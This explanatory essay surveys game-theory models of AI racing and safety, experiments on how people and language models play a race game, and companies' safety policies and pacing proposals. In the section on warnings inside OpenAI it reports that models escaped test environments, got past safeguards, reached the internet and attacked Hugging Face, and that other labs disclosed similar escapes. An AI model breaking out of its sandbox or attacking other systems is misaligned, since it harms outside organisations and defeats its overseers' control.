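A less decisive contest reduces the pressure to spend less on safety but doesn't remove it. In Gan's main example, a lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and making it twice as decisive raises that chance to 81%.

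But competitors act on what they expect, which may differ from today's market. A company or government that believes the first AGI will bring a permanent advantage has reason to act as if there will be only one winner, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

### Whether the choice is final

In the 2013 model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. Real companies release several AI systems a year and can change course when a rival does. In some models where firms adjust over time, they may hold back because they fear a shared disaster.

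*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competing firms may release a product too early when being first is an advantage. But they may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves. Early release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

### Whether safety always costs speed

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. Safety can also put real companies at a disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

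Safety can also be a selling point, because customers don't want a product that embarrasses them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer model or train the model further itself.

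In this model, more safety training reduces the cost of accidents, with diminishing returns. For example, four times as much training data might halve the cost. An agency with lower costs can also take business from its rivals, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. This is the opposite of the 2013 model's result.

The supplier has a weaker incentive because it pays for the safety work but has to bargain with its customers over fees, so it receives only part of the benefit and may invest too little. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement raises investment, though a very strict one may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

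A required minimum can also have less effect than expected when labs are racing. Gan tested what would happen if every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The three labs raised the share they used for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe fell, but only from 75% to 54%.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, which limits how far the argument that safety is a selling point applies. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that describes refunds correctly, since its own customers will complain otherwise. It has much less reason to pay for a model that won't help a stranger build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

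Customers also have to be able to recognise a safer product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with medicines. Drug companies have to pass extensive safety tests before they can sell a drug, and liability and insurance give them further reasons to be careful. Doctors and patients strongly prefer medicines with proven safety, but buyers of AI find safety hard to judge and may choose the model with better features or performance.

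## When fear of a shared disaster makes rivals slow down

A catastrophe that ruined every AI company would also ruin the one that caused it. Even a company that cares only about profit therefore has some reason to slow down, if slowing down lowers the risk.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for it in September 2026. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, from the same month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them.

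### A model of racing and pacing

In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold marks how much capability current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Even after a pause, the danger lasts until safety catches up with the AI that already exists.

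A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. The firm discounts future profits at rate *r* because it prefers money now to money later.

In the simplest case, the hazard (the yearly rate of disaster) is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and *r* is 0.25, with time in years. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 50% a year from its own progress and shrink by 30% from its rival's, a net growth rate of 20%. If both pace at half speed, the net rate is 10%.

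Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's growth by 10 points a year and removes the hazard. It is the better choice when the hazard is at least 0.1 a year, or in general at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If a firm's current profit is 1 a year, its total value is 1/(discount rate + hazard − growth rate). Joint pacing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or 6.7. Joint racing is worth more than that (10) if the hazard is 0.05, but less (5) if the hazard is 0.15.

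### Three ranges of risk

Fudenberg and Koh looked for strategies that are best replies to each other from every position the firms could reach. With these numbers, those strategies depend on the hazard as follows.

| Hazard per year | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

When the hazard is 0.05, a firm that races is guaranteed a payoff of at least 10 whatever its rival does. No agreement to pace can hold, because it would yield the firm only 6.7.

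In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace but may still race. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and a firm is level with a rival that will race whatever the firm does. Slowing down wouldn't reduce the danger, because the rival would still be above the safety threshold. The firm would only fall behind, and its value would drop from 5 to 2.2. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing, even though each firm would get 6.7 if both paced.

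The leading firm has more influence over the risk, which depends on the most capable AI. If the leader waits at the threshold, there is no risk until the follower catches up. At a hazard of 0.15, a year of waiting spares the leader a 14% chance of disaster but leaves its later profits about 22% lower than if it had raced, so it keeps racing.

Above 0.25, avoiding the danger is worth more than the lost profit, so a leader would rather wait for a while even if the follower never slows down. In general, this upper limit is (1 − *g*)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. The lower limit is smaller because a firm loses less when its rival slows down too.

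Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two limits fall to 0.05 and 0.125, since the firms give up less speed to stay safe. If the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, patient firms are also more willing to pace, because they care more about the high risks later in a race.

The starting point also matters, because an agreement to pace is easier to reach before capabilities get far ahead of safety. If the firms are level but already above the threshold, they would have to pause and live with the danger until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.15, they will do this only if the wait is shorter than about 1.3 years. Otherwise they keep racing.

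Cooperating firms may not choose the safest path. Fudenberg and Koh found that in part of the middle range, both firms could earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. This would benefit the firms but still expose everyone else to the risk.

The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and that neither can raise it by spending more on safety. In practice, companies disagree about how dangerous their AI models are, and a company that slows down could move staff and chips to safety research.

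### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

At a hazard of 0.15, pacing works only because each firm can see what the other is doing and respond. If they had to choose once and never change, their values would be:

| First firm | Second firm | Value to first | Value to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Races | Paces | 20 | 2.2 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though they would be better off if both cooperated. A firm that could race forever against a pacing rival would get a payoff of 20, so it would never pace.

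When firms can respond, the rival starts racing as soon as it sees the first firm speed up. Cheating is then worth 5 instead of 20, so pacing, which is worth 6.7, is the better choice. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger because one violation ends the cooperation for good.

AI companies usually can't see each other's progress straight away, because they use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that cheats builds a lead throughout the lag and keeps it even if the rival then races at full speed.

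By their formula, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 2.4 years when the hazard is 0.15. At 0.11, just above the lower limit, the longest lag is only about five months. Above 0.25 the lag no longer matters, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even against a rival who never responds.

The inputs are invented, so the lengths can't be used to estimate how long a real company could hide its progress. But they show that pacing needs the most transparency when the risk is only just high enough to justify it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal models.

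### The argument that a bigger disaster deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which two rivals rush to deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by it.

The first side to deploy pays the cost of deployment and, if the AGI works safely, gets most or all of its value. If the AGI fails, both sides suffer the same disaster. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 30 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deployment costs 8, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 200 in a disaster.

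A side that deploys first expects a payoff of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 − 8 = −24. If its rival deploys instead, it expects −40, because it faces the same 20% chance of disaster with no chance of the prize. So it deploys, even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed.

In this example the suicide region covers every AGI worth between 10 and 60. Below 10, the prize doesn't cover the cost of deployment. Above 60, deploying is worthwhile even after counting the risk.

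If a disaster would cost 400, the expected loss doubles both for the side that deploys and for the side that waits, so the difference between them stays the same. Each side still deploys once the AGI is worth more than 10, but the AGI would have to be worth 110 to justify the risk, so the worse disaster has enlarged the suicide region.

Fear of disaster can even speed a side up if it trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a disaster would again mean a loss of 200, and one side thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Its expected loss would be 60 if it let the rival go first, but 48 if it deployed an AGI with no value, so it would deploy even that. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium.

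### The argument that self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) uses similar assumptions to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused.

A safe victory is worth 1. When the winner takes everything, a rival's safe victory is worth 0. A catastrophe costs each side *C*, which can be much more than 1. If *C* is 5 and the states are equally capable, with only moderate luck involved in who wins, the appendix formulas give these values:

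| First state | Second state | Value to first | Value to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.08 | −0.43 |
| Races | Races | −0.33 | −0.33 |

A state that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too. Racing would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but the added risk of catastrophe would outweigh that gain. If it expects its rival to race, it does slightly better by racing. Both states pausing and both states racing are therefore Nash equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

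Here too, both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9, whatever they expect of each other. When winning has less of an advantage over losing, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower *C*. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.3 to the loser instead of 0, *C* only has to reach 0.8.

A capability gap makes the two states behave differently. When the leader is fairly sure to win, it gains little by racing and will pause at a lower *C* than the follower. The follower may see racing as its only chance. With a moderate gap of 0.2 and *C* at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races.

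The "moratorium" is milder than the word suggests, because a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, but more slowly and without risk. If both states pause, each can still hope to win safely. A real ban would remove that hope while it lasted, so it would be harder to sustain than the table implies if either state wanted superintelligence badly.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards the range where a pause makes sense, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new state safety institutes since 2023. These are good evidence of growing concern, but weak evidence that either government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

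### The assumption that separates them

In both papers, a disaster would hit everyone, and the result holds when the winner takes everything. The papers differ on what happens when one side holds back.

In Tan's model, if one side waits, the rival deploys an equally dangerous AGI. Waiting therefore can't reduce the chance of disaster, and the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing does reduce the danger. The risk disappears if the rival pauses too. If the rival races, the risk still falls from 15% to about 12%, because the pausing side might still win.

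If Tan's example were changed so that each side got 0 instead of −40 when neither deployed, deploying at −24 would be a mistake, and a worse disaster would be a stronger deterrent. Tan makes the same point about nuclear weapons. A state that doesn't strike first can hope that nobody will, so it has more reason to hold back as war becomes more destructive.

Tan defends the bleaker assumption by arguing that the AGI race has already started, so each side should assume its rival will accelerate. That is reasonable for two companies that are nearly level. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart on the Intelligence Index, and either company could expect the other to release a similar model soon.

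It fits the United States and China less well. The best Chinese models are three to seven months behind, so no Chinese rival is ready to deploy an equally capable system as soon as American companies hold back. If all the leading American companies slowed down together, they could lower the risk for at least a few months. Whether the benefit lasted would depend on what Chinese developers did when they caught up.

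The disagreement also affects how useful transparency would be. Fudenberg and Koh argue that transparency lets rivals catch cheating early enough to respond. Tan agrees that it calms the race while everyone is far from AGI, because a side that knows its rival isn't close has time to be careful. But near the end, Tan argues, a follower that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. The threat of a future race no longer deters it, because the first deployment settles the contest.

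### Which pressures make companies hurry

Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make a company put up a deposit that it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To make the company as careful as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice the loss a disaster would cause one side, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. The other is to give the loser of the race a share of the AGI's value. In the example where the loss from a disaster is 200, a share of about 45% would close the region.

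These remedies address different pressures, and Gan's November 2026 model helps to compare them. In that model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. When three labs are racing, each requires the month to cut cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, 0.25 points would be enough.

| Reason to hurry | Points per month |
|---|---|
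| Preferring to receive profits sooner | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the danger to the other two labs | 0.50 |
| Improving the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |

The last figure is so large partly because the first two reasons can't explain the model's assumed racing speed, so Gan set the pull of the prize to make up the difference. The breakdown therefore doesn't measure what motivates real labs.

The prize looks less dominant when the two pressures are compared by how much danger each adds. The contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if labs already count all the danger from their own research. The two pressures multiply each other, so a lab that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize.

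The contest accounts for an average of 65% of the extra risk across the two orders. That average falls to 44% if racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Sharing the prize would therefore probably reduce the danger a good deal, but how much depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe and on whether labs are already held responsible for the harm they cause.

Gan is pessimistic about voluntary restraint. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and if all three promise to slow down, each gains by breaking its promise. Gan also expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed.

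Labs in Gan's model choose one level of research and keep it, so they can't punish a rival who cheats. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, so they sometimes keep their promises. Gan's result applies well to a pledge that nobody can check, but it is too pessimistic about one that rivals can monitor.

### How people play a race game

The threat behind pacing works only if competitors respond to each other. The race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with pairs of people gives some evidence that they do.

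The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and then saw what the other had done. Each round paid as follows:

| Player's choice | Rival chose safe | Rival chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100, and players who tied for first split it. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option. Losers faced no setback and kept their small earnings.

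A little risk could therefore be well worth taking. In a nine-round game, one unsafe choice was enough to beat a player who always chose safe. Even when the maximum was 90%, that one choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback. This could help explain why people took about as many risks at a maximum of 90% as at 60%.

They took more when the maximum was 10%, a group the researchers added later, so the size of the risk did affect behaviour.

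In the unplanned analysis, a rival's unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round. In the planned analysis, the effect was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. Players who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, copying a rival can support either pacing or racing. It makes a threat to race believable, which helps keep both sides pacing, but once one side starts racing, it leads the other to race too. The experiment didn't include a shared disaster, so it can't show whether fear of one would lead people to hold back.

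### How AI models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. They compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 people. The table shows the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
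| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Most of the seven are small and cheap, and none is among the most capable models at the end of 2026.

The models played very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 100% of the time at the lowest risk and 54% of the time at the highest.

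People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all of them. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of the patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

The researchers also measured which facts best predicted a player's next choice. For people, the best predictor was the rival's last move, which carried 48% of the predictive weight. It carried 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on who was ahead. So a rival could hardly hold GPT-5-nano to an agreement by threatening to copy its moves.

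It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the game's state only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the comparison.

Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk had barely affected their choices.

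## What companies have done about safety while competing

Most race models predict that closely matched rivals will cut their precautions. The companies' record is only a rough test of this prediction, because a company may weaken a safety promise when a rival is catching up, when the promise has proved unworkable, when keeping it costs too much, or for several of these reasons at once. The clearest sign of competitive pressure is a written policy in which a company reserves the right to do less if its rivals do less, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published one.

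### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, it had to pause or delay training more advanced ones, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* explains.

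OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, to which it added a clause about rivals in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning, which resembles Tan's, is that one company's caution prevents less harm once someone else has released an equally dangerous system.

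This clause explicitly allows OpenAI to lower a requirement in response to competition, but it isn't evidence that the company has already done so.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it issued the third version of its policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause and divided its safeguards into two lists. One sets out what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other sets out what it thinks every leading developer should do.

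In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide list on its own. It makes separate commitments for when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the list too.

For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans barely differ from its industry-wide standard. If a model could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet that standard. The gap is wider for a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff. For such a model, the industry-wide standard calls for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log its critical development work, have AI search the logs for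 suspicious behaviour, and publish the findings.

Anthropic has said that competition influenced the change. In its policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

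By the company's own account, competition was therefore one of several causes. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards were also too difficult for any company to provide alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible", so even a developer with no rivals would have failed to meet it.

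No rival had yet forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and falling behind, and the company acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It had put its first set of stricter safeguards into use in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to face that pressure later.

Holden Karnofsky, who wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, defended the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The commenter argued that if they had meant it that way, the policy could have included that condition.

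A conditional promise can be at least as good as an unconditional one, since the threat to speed up sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the firms in that model start by holding back, whereas Anthropic starts with its own, less demanding plan and adopts the stricter standard once it is confident about the others. If every company did the same, each could wait indefinitely for the others to go first.

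### Warnings inside OpenAI

Written policies reveal little about what happens when a release date approaches. The best evidence comes from a New York Times investigation of 29 September 2026, which Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints in part. The newspaper saw emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

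Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. Better monitoring might not have prevented this, but the employees had been worried about the right part of the process.

The emails show that executives put a deadline ahead of a safety concern, but not why the deadline mattered so much. Fear that a rival would release first is a plausible reason, but a company may also hurry to please investors or customers. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of Abundant Security, blamed competition more directly. In 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a longer account of the investigation, he describes OpenAI as a fast-growing laboratory more focused on beating competitors than on protecting its infrastructure. That is an outsider's opinion, so competition is only a suspected cause.

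Some of what the newspaper found has little to do with a race, because it wouldn't help a company release a model sooner. In July, for example, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. The company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, at first disparaged their effort, then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain sensitive information about its technology (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI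 leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

This is stronger evidence than a missed warning alone, because people who dealt with the managers drew the conclusion themselves. But they were inferring a motive, and some of the complaints came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The more intense competition after that launch can't fully explain habits that were already there.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and takes concerns seriously. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

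The company also accepted some delays. In late September it paused training its most advanced models after they got past new safeguards and reached the internet. On 28 September it announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

OpenAI held back a model it could have sold, even though Anthropic was almost level with it. But this was after a public failure, when releasing another unsafe model might have hurt it more than a delay. The episode is evidence that a visible accident can slow a company down, but weaker evidence that a private warning can.

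OpenAI may be unusually bad on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research non-profit, told the New York Times that the company's safety measures seemed very poor and its training careless, but that its competitors weren't much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed cases in which their models escaped a test environment and attacked other computer systems.

### The race to the top

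Dario Amodei accepts that competition can reduce safety, but argues that it can also improve it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top", meaning that one company adopts a good practice and market pressure pushes the others to copy it. The phrase does not refer to building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Recruitment is Amodei's main example. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and many who joined Anthropic did so because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, Amodei writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

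If Anthropic publishes a technique for stopping a model from giving dangerous help, rivals can use it without having to develop it themselves. Published risk analyses can also help governments and the public oversee the whole industry.

Some of the record supports this. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added comparable filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts all of this as success, but it is judging its own strategy, and the fact that these steps came later doesn't prove that its example caused them. The recruitment story is also plausible, but it relies on Amodei's account.

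A clearer example came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Whether OpenAI gives evaluators equally good access will be better evidence than its promise.

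The main evidence against a race to the top comes from Anthropic, the company most closely associated with the idea. Anthropic had hoped that its danger thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it admits that this mostly didn't happen. It then withdrew its strictest promise, partly because of competition.

The race to the top has worked best for safeguards that do little to slow companies down. A company can publish a safety policy or copy a rival's filter without falling far behind, and may win recruits and customers by doing so. Pausing a model means giving up revenue and perhaps the lead, and Amodei has turned to other methods for slowing down. Tsoy's model gives a similar reason to doubt the race to the top, since companies have more incentive to prevent harms that their customers notice than harms to strangers.

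### The proposals to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei still thought it was impossible to slow AI down because authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back. In his September essay, he called for companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Puel (2026) contrasts the two positions in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. The first was that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. Amodei feared that a more capable group could cause catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

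Extra time would also be more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

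The September plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

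Anthropic committed only to the first step. Puel describes this as the first time a laboratory had promised unilateral measures, but considers the measures modest. Evaluators can reveal that a company is moving too fast, but they don't slow it down. They matter more as preparation for the second step, because rivals can hold each other to a pace only if they can find out when someone exceeds it.

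In the November essay, Amodei described a proposed law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the development of frontier models generally. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei announced further voluntary steps in line with the proposed law.

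In the essay, Amodei still rejects a complete stop, arguing that it would be infeasible, would give up large benefits, and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The antitrust obstacle

The second step of the September plan may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If a town's bakers agreed to bake less bread, customers would pay more or go without. AI companies that agreed to improve their products more slowly could harm customers in a similar way, even if they did it for safety.

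Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Amodei wrote that agreeing on a pace would require an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, using the companies' public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

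American law generally treats an agreement differently from independent decisions that happen to match. A company can usually watch a rival slow down and decide for itself to do the same. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model adjust their pace this way, without a contract. But real companies would find it hard to settle on a common speed without discussing it, and a plaintiff could quote any public promise to match a rival. Even a weak lawsuit might therefore make companies more cautious about cooperating.

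A waiver could remove the risk, but it could also protect companies that used safety as a cover for limiting competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". An exemption for safety standards, but not for prices or products, would only partly answer their objection, because limiting the speed of AI development directly affects which products customers can buy.

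### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control:

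| Layer | Its job |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Judge independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company acts on them |

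The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The third layer overlaps with Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators. The fourth could help with the problem at OpenAI, where employees' warnings reached only executives who had a release date to meet. A board committee that heard about such warnings could overrule the executives.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development, so a company could pass every audit without slowing work on its next model.

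The reports go to each company's own board, so they wouldn't help a rival decide whether to hold back. No Chinese company signed either.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

According to Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

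### Who gains from a slowdown

Anthropic was arguably ahead when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and critics saw a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all three steps of the September plan benefit Anthropic. The company would get the government to impose tests and audits that it already carries out, so the new rules would cost its competitors more. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was still preparing to go public.

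Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are backed by the government and the threat of large fines. AI evaluators would work beside Anthropic employees who earn far more, and many might hope to join the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, which failed to stop a huge accounting fraud. The objection is strongest while the evaluators' access depends on the company's goodwill, and weaker if a law guarantees their access and someone other than the company pays them.

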